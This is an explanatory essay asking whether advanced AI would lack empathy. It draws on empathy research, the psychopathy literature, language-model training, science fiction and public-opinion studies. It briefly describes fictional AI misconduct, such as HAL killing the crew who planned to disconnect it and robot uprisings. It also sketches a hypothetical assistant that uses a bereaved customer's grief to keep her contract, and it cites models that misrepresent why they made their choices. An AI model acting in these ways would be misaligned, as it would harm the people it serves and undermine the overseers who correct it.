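# Will Advanced AI Lack Empathy? The Image of the Cold Machine, and Whether Intelligence and Compassion Are Linked

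## What would it mean for a machine to lack empathy?

Empathy is the capacity to understand or share what another being thinks and feels. Fiction writers have long asked whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have it, and researchers have taken up the question more recently. Many people expect a machine much more intelligent than humans to be indifferent to them. Others expect great intelligence to bring kindness with it, and some think a machine cannot feel for anybody because it has no feelings. They disagree partly about facts and partly because the word "empathy" covers several abilities that do not always occur together.

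### Three kinds of empathy

Cognitive empathy is correctly working out what another being thinks or feels. Psychologists also call it theory of mind, mentalizing or perspective-taking. Affective empathy is sharing another's feeling, such as being distressed by someone else's distress. Compassion, or concern, is wanting another to fare well and being moved to help, whether or not one shares the feeling.

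Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, defines the shared kind more strictly, with four conditions: the observer has an emotion, it resembles the other person's, seeing or imagining the other person's emotion caused it, and the observer knows that it came from the other person. A small child who cries because another child is crying may fail the last condition, and psychologists call that emotional contagion. *The Role of Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Spouses' Support Interactions* notes that some researchers use the emotional side of empathy to mean concern, while others use it to mean a matching emotion. A claim that machines "lack affective empathy" can therefore mean either that they feel no concern for others or that they don't share others' emotions.

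Singer's group built a task that uses short videos to measure both mentalizing, or working out what others think, and shared feeling in the same person. They found no significant correlation between the two, so people who strongly shared others' feelings were not necessarily good at mentalizing. Clinical research also suggests that one can be impaired without the other. Singer reports that autistic people tend to have difficulty with mentalizing but show no deficit in shared feeling once researchers allow for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions.

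The usual example of understanding without concern is a con artist who sees that his victim is lonely and does not mind. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies, with 5,328 participants, on the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a manipulative, cynical outlook) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsivity). Narcissism fits the example fairly well, since it was associated with slightly lower affective empathy (a correlation of −.134) and had no reliable link with cognitive empathy (.061). Psychopathic traits fit it less well than their reputation suggests. They were associated with lower affective empathy (−.347) but also with lower cognitive empathy (−.229), though the second result varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find a correlation of either sign. The studies relied on questionnaires, and Shukla and Upadhyay point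 out that people's reports of their own empathy reflect their motivation to empathize more than their skill. So some callous people are skilled at reading others, but callousness does not usually come with exceptional skill at it.

A nurse can show the opposite combination, helping well without taking on the patient's pain. Singer describes an experiment in which participants trained first in empathy and then in compassion, and watched videos of people suffering. The empathy training made them feel worse, while the compassion training returned their negative feelings to the starting level, added positive ones, and increased activity in a different set of brain areas. The difference matters because shared distress can lead to burnout, a risk that *Combining Virtual Reality and Biofeedback to Foster Empathic Abilities in Humans* also describes.

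Some people feel another person's distress so strongly that they cannot help. One standard questionnaire asks people whether they "go to pieces" when they see somebody who badly needs help. *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency* (Hortensius, Schutter and de Gelder, 2016) reports that, in earlier experiments, people who helped because they were upset helped less when they could easily leave, while people who helped out of sympathy did not. *Why help others?* describes a two-year-old who sees his mother's injured leg and strokes his own instead of comforting her.

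Distress does not always get in the way, however. Hortensius and colleagues showed 30 students one-second films of a woman fainting or standing up, and timed how fast they then pressed a button. Students prone to distress reacted faster to the fainting, as did students prone to sympathy. In a second experiment with varying numbers of bystanders, the researchers expected distress-prone students to slow down as the crowd grew. They found no significant effect of that kind, but students who habitually took other people's perspectives did slow down. Pressing a button is not the same as helping, but the result is a reason not to treat any one of the three kinds of empathy as the useful one.

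### Intelligence and moral motivation

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many situations, which is broader than what psychologists usually measure, such as IQ. The definition does not specify which goals. A chemist who is good at finding medicines would probably be good at finding poisons. Intelligence could still influence what an agent wants, and philosophers dispute the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake).

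Anyone who pursues goals among people does better by understanding them, so a highly intelligent machine that dealt with people would probably have plenty of cognitive empathy, but it might lack concern for them.

Morality divides in a similar way, into competence and motivation. Moral competence is the ability to understand moral norms, predict harm and explain moral judgements. Moral motivation is being moved to avoid harm, to help and to be fair. Philosophers call someone who has the competence but none of the motivation an "amoralist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who makes moral judgements and remains indifferent to them. Motivational internalists deny that such a person can exist. On their view, which Bromwich (2013) sets out, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something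 is necessarily motivated to do it. They would say that the amoralist only repeats other people's moral words. Externalists disagree and point to apparent real cases, including psychopaths.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. Some dilemmas involved harm at a distance, such as flipping a switch that sends a trolley towards one person and away from five. Others involved physical contact, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted harm at a distance more readily than harm by physical contact, and the groups did not differ significantly. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right from wrong but do not care about it.

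In a group of only fourteen people, a real difference could go unnoticed. Participants also answered a "Would you" question, which is not quite the same as judging whether the act is right. Later work suggests that the gap between knowing what is right and caring about it is real, though people high in psychopathy may differ in both. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites studies in which psychopathy predicted what people chose to do in a dilemma but not what they judged to be right. *Beyond Trolleyology*, however, reports a study of American online workers which suggests that people high in psychopathy also differ in their understanding of what society considers wrong.

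Researchers who study AI also use the distinction, but they define its terms differently. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, so their definition of competence includes part of motivation. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of the skills of AI models, lists judgement and motivation separately, and counts a model as morally motivated if its behaviour stays consistent with its stated principles under pressure. This tests only consistency, so a model that stated callous principles and kept to them could pass.

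Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model may give a good answer to a moral question by reasoning about it or by reproducing similar answers from its training data, and an examiner cannot tell which from the answer alone. Even a good explanation may be a poor guide to how a model will act, since some models, according to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), justify their choices in loftier terms than the choices merit.

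### How a language model learns to answer

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. In the first and largest stage, called pretraining, the model works through a very large body of writing and estimates at each point which word or piece of a word comes next. A program compares the estimate with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. This procedure isn't designed to produce kindness. But to predict letters of condolence well, a model has to capture a good deal about how people grieve and how others console them, and it learns to continue threats and swindles by the same method. Prediction can also produce more than a store of phrases. Freire and colleagues describe a model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal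 moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. Freire and colleagues add that such representations do not establish understanding in the human sense.

Post-training, the later stages of training, shapes how the model answers and behaves. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) mentions two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning with human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. These methods teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful content. If the judges prefer warm answers, the model will also give warmer ones. An assistant's apparent concern may come from the human writing it learned to continue,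 from its developer's choices, or from both. If it comes mainly from the developer's choices, another developer could make an equally capable model that doesn't show this concern.

### Four claims about intelligence and concern

The popular expectations about advanced AI come down to four claims:

1. Greater intelligence reduces concern for others.
2. Intelligence does not bring concern, so a machine lacks it unless someone puts it there.
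3. Machines cannot feel, and so cannot empathise.
4. Intelligence brings concern.

If greater intelligence reduces concern, more intelligent people should be less compassionate than others of similar age, schooling and income. Models from one developer should also become less considerate as they become more capable, if the post-training stays the same. Finding no relation, or a positive one, would count against the claim. A highly intelligent but indifferent machine would not do much to support it, because the machine may never have had any concern for intelligence to reduce.

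Such a machine would be good evidence that intelligence does not guarantee concern, which is half of the second claim. The other half, "unless someone puts it there", could still be wrong, because concern might arise from pretraining on human writing without anyone intending it. Researchers can investigate this by comparing a model before and after post-training, and by varying the training text. The claim gains support if consideration for others appears only when developers train for it, and loses support if it appears regularly without such training.

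People who think that intelligence brings concern for others need to show that more capable systems tend to show more concern. They also need to rule out the possibility that this could be because developers put more work into the manners of their newest and most capable models. The best evidence would be concern in capable systems whose training had not favoured it. One capable, indifferent agent would refute the claim that intelligence always brings concern, but not the weaker claim that it usually does.

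We can learn much less from behaviour about whether machines can feel. The answer depends on what consciousness requires, and there is no accepted theory of that. Freire and colleagues contrast functionalists, who think the right organisation would be enough for consciousness in any material, with philosophers and scientists who think a living body or particular biological mechanisms may be necessary. Most experts doubt that present systems feel anything. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited by Freire and colleagues, 82.42% rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems were conscious and 3.39% accepted or leaned towards it, though the survey predates the present chat assistants. In a later survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they would by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

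If machines feel nothing, they have no affective empathy, but they may still have cognitive empathy, which requires only correct inferences. Whether they can have compassion depends on what compassion is. Singer treats it as an emotion as well as a motive, and on that view an unfeeling machine has none. But if wanting someone to fare well can consist in reliably choosing what is good for them, even when that sets back one's other goals, a machine could do that without feeling anything. Compassion in this second sense matters most to the people the machine affects.

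### A message from a bereaved user

Suppose a phone company runs an assistant built on a language model, and a woman writes to tell it her father died on Tuesday. She wants to cancel his contract but cannot find the account number, and she mentions that she keeps calling his voicemail.

A simple program would detect a cancellation request. An assistant with good cognitive empathy would also infer that she is grieving, that she rings the voicemail to hear her father's voice, and that she may not have realised that cancelling the contract could erase the greeting. She has said none of this outright. These inferences draw on knowledge of phone contracts and people, and pretraining can supply both.

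The assistant then writes that it is very sorry for her loss. This is weak evidence of anything, because condolences are common in human writing and post-training may well have encouraged them. The assistant could write that and still cancel the line a moment later.

An observer can learn more from what the assistant does. It might find the account without the number, spare her a second round of questions, and suggest that she save the greeting before closing the account. If it can also explain why erasing the recording would hurt her, it shows moral competence. To learn about its motivation, the observer would have to see what it does when helping her conflicts with another goal, for example when the company scores the assistant on the number of contracts it keeps. An assistant that behaved like the con artist would understand the voicemail just as well but use it to sell her another year,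 while one that behaved like the nurse would help her save the recording and close the account.

The conversation cannot show whether the machine feels anything. Freire and colleagues argue that first-person or emotional wording is not proof of experience, and they favour a suggestion by Shanahan and colleagues that such dialogue is best understood as role-play. They also warn of the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which users attribute more understanding or empathy to a program than its workings justify. A bereaved person at night is likely to be susceptible to it. Butlin and colleagues, whose work Freire and colleagues summarise, look instead for features of a system's internal organisation that the main scientific theories associate with consciousness. They conclude that current systems do not appear to be conscious, and that developers might design future ones with some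 of those features.

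## Where does the image of the cold machine come from?

The oldest imagined machines were helpful. In the *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, the smith god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens who have intelligence, voice and strength and serve him faithfully. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 Royal Society report based on four workshops with more than 150 experts, begins its history of AI stories with them. Suspicion came later, in rumours that medieval scholars such as Roger Bacon had made a bronze head that could answer any question. These stories tend to end with the head's destruction. Their moral was that mortals should not hold such power, and nobody in them worries about whether the head has feelings.

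In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), the automaton's lack of feeling does matter. A student called Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, who says almost nothing but "Ach, ach!", and he takes this for deep understanding. When he discovers that she is an automaton, he goes mad and eventually kills himself. Attributing understanding to a machine in this way became known as the ELIZA effect a century and a half later.

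Since then, writers have created three kinds of troubling machine that people often confuse: one that feels nothing, one that follows its instructions too literally, and one that hates or rebels. Only the first is really cold; a machine that hates people has strong feelings about them.

### The machine that feels nothing

H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) opens with a famous description of cold intelligence, in which Martian "intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic" study the Earth and plan to take it. The Martians are living creatures, though they fight from inside machines. The narrator later speculates that evolving greater intelligence reduced their concern for others. They may descend from creatures like us, whose brains and hands developed at the expense of the rest of the body, and he thinks that a brain without a body would become merely selfish, with no underlying emotions.

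Wells's Martians have some feeling, since they look at the Earth with "envious eyes". Wells also thought people could behave like Martians without losing their emotions. His narrator asks readers, before they judge the invaders, to remember what European settlers did to the people of Tasmania. The Royal Society similarly suggests that the fear that AI will dominate us may reflect the history of groups who justified ruling others by claiming to be more intelligent.

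Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) separates intelligence from empathy more carefully. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter, has to identify androids that are as clever as people, and he does so with the Voigt-Kampff test. He describes situations that often involve harm to animals, such as receiving a calfskin wallet as a present, while instruments record tiny reactions in the subject's face and eyes. An android may know what a person ought to feel, but its body reacts too late or too little. The test is meant to detect affective empathy in a subject who may have plenty of cognitive empathy.

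Dick's androids have emotions, and one cries out in anguish when Deckard kills his wife. But they are indifferent to the suffering of other creatures. An android called Pris cuts the legs off a spider to see how many it needs. Dick also gives reasons to doubt the test, however. Some psychiatrists in the novel fear that certain mentally ill people would fail it, and a human bounty hunter, Phil Resch, has no empathy for androids and enjoys killing them. Ridley Scott's film of the book, *Blade Runner* (1982), goes further. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) points out that the film's artificial people often show more emotion and empathy than the humans do.

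In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future warns a woman that the robot hunting her feels no "pity, or remorse, or fear". The robot is dangerous both because it lacks these feelings and because its mission is to kill her. In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), people have reprogrammed a machine of the same type to protect her son. It protects him with the same persistence, and tells him at the end that it understands why people cry but could never do so itself. In both films, the machine's treatment of people depends almost entirely on its assigned goal.

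*Star Trek* has kinder examples. Spock, in the original series (1966–69), is half human and half Vulcan. Vulcans have strong emotions but train themselves to control them, so Spock does have feelings, though his crewmates sometimes treat him as if he had none. He is loyal to them, and in *The Wrath of Khan* (1982) he gives his life to save the ship. Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–94), lacks emotions for most of the series, yet he looks after his cat, keeps his promises and risks himself for his friends. His brother Lore, built by the same scientist, has emotions and is vain, resentful and murderous. If compassion can consist in reliably choosing what is good for others, then only Data is compassionate, even though Lore is the one with emotions.

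Even so, Data wants to become more human, and the series treats his lack of emotion as a deficiency. This fits a pattern that Morrison describes in *Ethical depictions of neurodivergence in SF about AI*. When AI characters interact with humans in science fiction, writers present strong emotional ability as good and its absence as bad. Morrison objects that this implies people without the usual emotional responses have less value.

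### The machine that follows its instructions too literally

*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) leaves open whether HAL 9000, the ship's computer, has emotions, though HAL is easy to remember as cold because it has a calm voice and kills most of its crew. When a television interviewer asks about HAL's emotions, one of the astronauts answers that it acts as though it has them, because its makers wanted it to be easy to talk to, and that nobody can really know. HAL later reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find, and they discuss disconnecting it. It reads their lips and begins killing them. As the survivor removes its memory, HAL tells him that it is afraid.

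Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, gives a fuller explanation. HAL's makers designed it to report information accurately, but its superiors ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew. The conflict led to its breakdown. On this account, HAL killed the crew because people had given it instructions it could not reconcile, not because it was too intelligent to care about them.

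Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows that a machine can do harm even when its instructions are consistent. Its robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm. They take away anything that might hurt someone, including tools and sports, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. The robots never disobey and show no ill will, but their instructions leave out everything people want from life besides safety.

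Isaac Asimov got many plots from similar problems with his Laws of Robotics, which require robots to protect humans, obey orders and preserve themselves, in that order of importance. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an irritated man tells a robot to get lost, and it hides among dozens of identical robots. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls the Laws "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*.

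### The machine that hates or rebels

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its Robots are artificial people made of something like flesh, and the factory leaves out whatever a worker does not need, including most feelings. Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, wants to give them pain so they will stop damaging themselves. Later Helena, the director's wife, persuades him to make some of them more like humans. She hopes they will understand people and stop hating them, but a Robot called Radius tells her he wants to be people's master. The Robots rise up and kill everyone except a builder who works with his hands.

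Čapek does not settle what caused the revolt. One of the managers works out that Gall changed far too few Robots to make a difference. But at the end of the play two Robots each offer to die in place of the other, and the builder sees them as a new Adam and Eve. Because these machines can feel, they can love as well as hate, so the play is a poor example of the dangers of coldness.

*The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes rebellion as the most potent fear about AI, and says writers have retold the story as technology has changed. It traces the fear to a contradictory desire for machines that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". *Enslaved Minds*, which also discusses *R.U.R.*, compares the rebels to human slaves and suggests that intelligent machines might be equally justified in trying to break free. Such a rebel has a grievance, so it must care how others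 treat it. Some fictional machines go beyond grievance, such as the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), which keeps five people alive for over a century to torture them because it hates humanity.

*The Terminator* may have helped to blur these differences because it has two kinds of machine. Skynet, a military AI, becomes self-aware, sees humans as a threat and starts a nuclear war. The robot it sends to kill one woman simply carries out the order. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* merges the two into a single antagonistic robot "driven only by ruthless logic". Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, adds that people tend to imagine powerful AI as having a "Machiavellian soul". But logic alone gives a machine no reason to oppose anybody, so the hostility has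 to come from a goal or a feeling.

The remedy depends on which machine people have in mind. Clearer instructions might have saved HAL's crew, but they would not have satisfied Radius, who objected to taking orders at all. Giving emotions to an unfeeling machine could produce something like Lore.

### Warm machines

Asimov's first robot story, published in 1940 and later retitled "Robbie", is about a robot nursemaid who plays with a girl named Gloria and loves to hear her tell "Cinderella". Her mother worries that Robbie has no soul. Her father replies that a machine made to be kind cannot help being kind, but her mother sends Robbie away. When Gloria later runs in front of a tractor, Robbie saves her. His affection comes from his design and has little to do with intelligence, since he is far less capable than an adult and cannot speak.

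The robot hero of *WALL-E* (2008) is also warm without being especially clever. He is lonely, collects things people have thrown away, and shelters another robot when she shuts down. The film also has a literal-minded machine, a spaceship autopilot that prevents the passengers from returning to Earth because of a centuries-old order.

Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), is warm and highly intelligent. McCullough recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Media Representation* that she forms a loving relationship with her user, Theodore, and comes to experience love, fear and jealousy. She also outgrows him. She tells him that she loves 641 other people, and she eventually leaves with the other operating systems even though she cares about him.

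The strongest fictional case for kind superintelligence is probably in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a society where people live in comfort and freedom, and the Royal Society calls the series the most sustained fictional treatment of government by benevolent AI. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a Mind still mourns the people it killed in a war eight centuries earlier. Banks doesn't attribute this concern to intelligence alone. The Minds stay and take an interest in people partly because of what their makers put into them. In the same novel, AIs designed to be perfect, without any of their makers' culture, promptly leave the material universe.

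### Does the cold machine dominate?

Cave and Dihal think every robot rebel has a benevolent counterpart, such as C-3PO in *Star Wars*, but kind and hostile machines need not be equally common. In *Becoming Woman Before Becoming Human*, a study of the 100 highest-grossing films with robots, cyborgs or similar characters, the antagonist is the most common type. Antagonists can be cold, literal-minded or full of hatred, so this does not show how many of them lack feeling. For *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a language model labelled machines' bad decisions in 783 works. It applied "lacks empathy" to 0.5% of the reasons for those decisions but to 18.4% of the ways the machines behaved. If these automatic labels are reliable, this suggests that coldness more often describes how fictional machines behave than why they make bad decisions.

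Computing researchers seem to prefer gentler examples. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) examined 121 mentions of fictional robots in research papers and found that most were neutral or utopian.

The broadest attempt to sort these stories is Cave and Dihal's survey of about 300 fictional and non-fictional works, which they published in 2019 as *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. According to Baker, the survey concentrated on the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and included the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction that was still in print or had become classic, and non-fiction by writers such as Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil. Cave and Dihal found four hopes, each with a matching fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, describe them roughly as follows:

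| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI transforms medicine so that people could live forever | Inhumanity: AI enhances our bodies until we are more machine than human |
| Ease: computers do more of our daily tasks | Obsolescence: machines replace the need for people |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | Alienation: people prefer AI to one another |
| Dominance: AI strengthens a country's military power | Uprising: computers become more powerful than us and turn on us |

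Lack of feeling is not one of the four fears. "Inhumanity" here refers to humans losing their identity as they become more like machines. Alienation almost requires a machine that seems warm, because few people would give up their friends for a cold one. An uprising could involve any of the three troubling machines, and the Terminator and Radius would both be examples of this fear.

Cold machines may still be common in these stories, because Cave and Dihal sorted the stories by what happens to people. They argue that control turns each hope into its fear. Sorting by what machines feel might give quite different categories. An obedient but cold machine could still put people out of work, and an affectionate one could still take over. Cave and Dihal's categories therefore suggest that a story can express most of the common fears about AI without settling whether the machine feels anything.

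### Reason and feeling as rivals

The idea that a very rational being would feel little is much older than science fiction. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato compares the soul to a charioteer with two horses, one obedient and the other unruly. The charioteer stands for reason and has to restrain the unruly horse, which stands for appetite. Plato worried about desire escaping the control of reason, but many Romantic and Victorian writers worried about reason without feeling. In Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* (1854), Thomas Gradgrind runs a school where children learn nothing but facts. When he later begs Bitzer, a former pupil, for mercy and asks whether he has a heart, Bitzer replies that his blood could not circulate without one.

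People who think reason and feeling conflict may mean that strong feeling disturbs judgement, or that better reasoning reduces feeling. The first claim is sometimes true, as when someone sends a letter in anger. The second does not follow from it, since someone can feel strongly and still reason well, as a good doctor can love her patients and read their scans correctly.

Removing feeling may not improve reasoning. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had surgery for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt very little and made disastrous decisions about work and money. His case does not prove that good decisions need emotion, because brain damage can affect several abilities at once, but it counts against the assumption that a person without emotion would be as rational as a Vulcan from *Star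 Trek*.

The rivalry is even harder to apply to computers. Wells imagined creatures whose brains had grown while their bodies, and the emotions that depended on them, wasted away. Computers have not gone through this and may never have had feelings to lose. Wells's other idea, that emotion depends on having a body, is closer to the present debate about whether machines can feel.

### Why writers make machines cold

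An unfeeling enemy is useful in a thriller. The hero cannot appeal to its pity or frighten it, so she has to run or fight, and audiences can watch her destroy it without much guilt. A calm character also makes a good foil for emotional ones, which is why Spock spends so much time arguing with the ship's doctor. A machine without feelings also has something to learn, and Data's attempts to understand jokes and friendship gave writers plots for years.

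The Royal Society gives more general reasons for frightening stories. Conflict holds an audience's attention, while a perfect world makes a dull story. Films and television also need bodies on the screen, which encourages writers to make AI look human and take part in human quarrels. Studios often approve films because they resemble earlier commercial successes, and *The Terminator* had five sequels by 2019. British newspapers and websites often use the Terminator as a quick picture for articles about AI safety.

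These pressures do not make a hostile machine inevitable. Japanese writers need conflict too, yet the Royal Society reports that people in Japan most often use Doraemon, a plump, friendly blue robot cat, to portray intelligent machines. Japanese stories also present robots more often as friends or tools, and less often as slaves or servants, so the robots have less to rebel against.

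## Do people expect smarter machines to be colder?

Cold machines are common in fiction, but audiences may not believe in them, or may not think that intelligence made them cold. Most research on this subject looks for a connection between what people watch and what they think of AI. Psychologists have only recently tested directly whether people expect a more intelligent machine to care less about others. In Britain, at least, people seem to expect the opposite and rate a more intelligent AI as more moral, though not usually as safer.

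### What fiction does to expectations

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender to make the sample resemble the population. Asked to tick what AI can do from a list, about half chose "replace human jobs", 19% chose "take over the world", and only 7% chose "feel emotion". It is hard to tell whether films taught people to doubt that AI can feel. Those who named entertainment as a source of information about AI were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world.

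Whether people found the portrayals realistic mattered more. Excluding neutral answers, 42% of those who thought entertainment media showed AI realistically also thought they could have an emotional relationship with an AI, compared with 15% of those who found the portrayals unrealistic. The two groups differed much less in their belief in a takeover (24% and 19%), and those who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future. These correlations don't show that the portrayals changed anyone's mind. Someone who can already imagine loving an AI may find *Her* realistic for that reason.

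Other surveys have had mixed results on whether science fiction makes people afraid. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research published in English, describes several. In a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans, Liang and Lee found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after allowing for demographic differences. But in a later American survey, Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Fans who followed technology news were more supportive, and fans who often talked about technology were less so. Pintér concludes that fiction gives lay people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, and that its influence is complex and depends heavily on context. He also notes that there are few experiments and no long-term studies.

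Experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence because researchers decide who sees what. In one American experiment that Pintér describes, participants who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than those who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including some of menacing film AIs, did not change opinions by themselves, though they altered the effect of the texts. But a still picture in an online survey is a poor substitute for a two-hour film.

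In a master's dissertation, *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, Dorfling (2020) surveyed viewers of *I, Robot* (2004), in which an AI tries to take control of people for their own protection, and *Chappie* (2015), about a police robot that learns like a child. The films affected viewers' attitudes immediately afterwards, but the effect soon faded. The films had little influence on fears and expectations, because viewers mostly used them to picture ideas about AI that they had picked up elsewhere.

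Fiction may affect what people can imagine more than what they believe. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) is based on interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected.

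The students easily imagined bad futures, often by referring to a film, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures tended to be short and ordinary, such as better healthcare or robots that washed the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, and one said *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it. Yet most thought the films were exaggerated, and they typically placed the worst scenarios one or two centuries away. Students in the later interviews relied more on their own experience of AI.

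These interviews cannot show that fiction caused the gap, because disasters may be easier to describe than contentment anyway. Pintér also worked on both the interviews and the Hungarian review, so the two are not independent. The content of the bad futures is more relevant to the question of coldness. The students talked about uprisings, machine dictatorships, and people becoming useless or alienated, none of which requires a machine without feelings.

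Warm machines worry people too. Pintér reports that when Cave and colleagues asked a large sample of people in England about four hopes and four fears for AI, only the hopes for an easier life and a much longer life aroused more excitement than concern. So the prospect of AI as a perfect friend aroused more concern than excitement. In the American survey by Nader and colleagues, 51% said they would not be comfortable with an AI caring for them or a loved one.

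Nearly half of that survey's respondents were optimistic about AI's future and only a fifth were pessimistic, but they answered before ChatGPT existed. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025) found that Americans viewed AI science more negatively than science in general, and that their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025. Their strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. That concern applies at least as well to a machine that follows its instructions too literally as to one that feels nothing.

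### The ability to act and the ability to feel

How people think about minds in general may also lead them to expect machines to be unfeeling. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people online to compare pairs of characters and judge which was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or making plans. The characters included a baby, a dog, adult humans, God, and Kismet, a robot that could make facial expressions.

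Participants' answers fell along two dimensions. Gray, Gray and Wegner called one "experience", which covered capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, and the other "agency", which covered capacities such as self-control, memory and planning. Participants rated adult humans high on both. They rated a baby high on experience and low on agency, and God the reverse. They gave Kismet a moderate rating on agency and a very low one on experience.

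Kismet's ratings resemble the cold machine, except that agency also included morality and recognising other people's emotions. People who think about minds this way group cognitive empathy with planning and memory, and affective empathy with pain and joy. They could expect a cleverer robot to be better at reading people and telling right from wrong, but still to feel nothing. The survey could not test this because it included only one robot and did not vary its intelligence.

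### OmegaAI and Tom

Myers and Everett did vary the intelligence in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026). They report nine studies, four of them pilots, with 3,895 participants in total. They preregistered every study, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. In the five main studies, British participants recruited online read about a fictional AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

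The first of these had 695 participants, who read that experts had tested the intelligence of OmegaAI or Tom and found it either extremely high or very low. Participants were asked to suppose that the experts were right, and then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the agent would be, on scales from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

Participants rated the highly intelligent agents as more moral. Described intelligence accounted for about 12% of the variation in morality ratings that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.116), which psychologists usually regard as a medium to large effect. Other participants, who read about the agent's morality instead, rated the moral agents as more intelligent (partial eta squared = 0.15). They rated Tom as particularly unintelligent when he was described as immoral.

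In the second study, 739 people rated the same agent twice. One group first read that the agent had very low intelligence, and then that its intelligence had risen enormously, through a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. Participants rated both as more moral afterwards, but the coefficients that Myers and Everett report imply a larger rise for OmegaAI, about 1.1 points on the seven-point scale compared with about 0.2 for Tom.

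A stronger link between intelligence and morality would make more sense in humans, who depend on one another's cooperation and so often have selfish reasons to behave well. Myers and Everett suggest that people think morality comes naturally to humans, without great intelligence, but that a machine would have to work it out. If so, their participants accepted part of the image of the cold machine, because they assumed that a machine starts without moral feelings, but they expected intelligence to make up for this.

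### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

A high rating for morality could mean that OmegaAI would know what is right or that it would want to do what is right. The remaining three studies separated these two meanings. Their instructions also defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent had, as discussions of the orthogonality thesis do.

Three questions measured moral competence (knowing norms, predicting outcomes and explaining judgements), and three measured moral motivation (avoiding harm, helping others and being fair).

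In the first of these studies, which had 353 participants, some read about a highly intelligent agent and others about an unintelligent one. The agent's intelligence had a very large effect on ratings of its competence (partial eta squared 0.50) and a smaller but still considerable effect on ratings of its motivation (0.16). Participants also rated OmegaAI lower than Tom on both.

Another 362 people rated the agent before and after its intelligence rose. Ratings of its competence increased by about 2.4 points, with no significant difference between Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of its motivation increased less, with a larger effect for OmegaAI (1.07 standard deviations) than for Tom (0.56).

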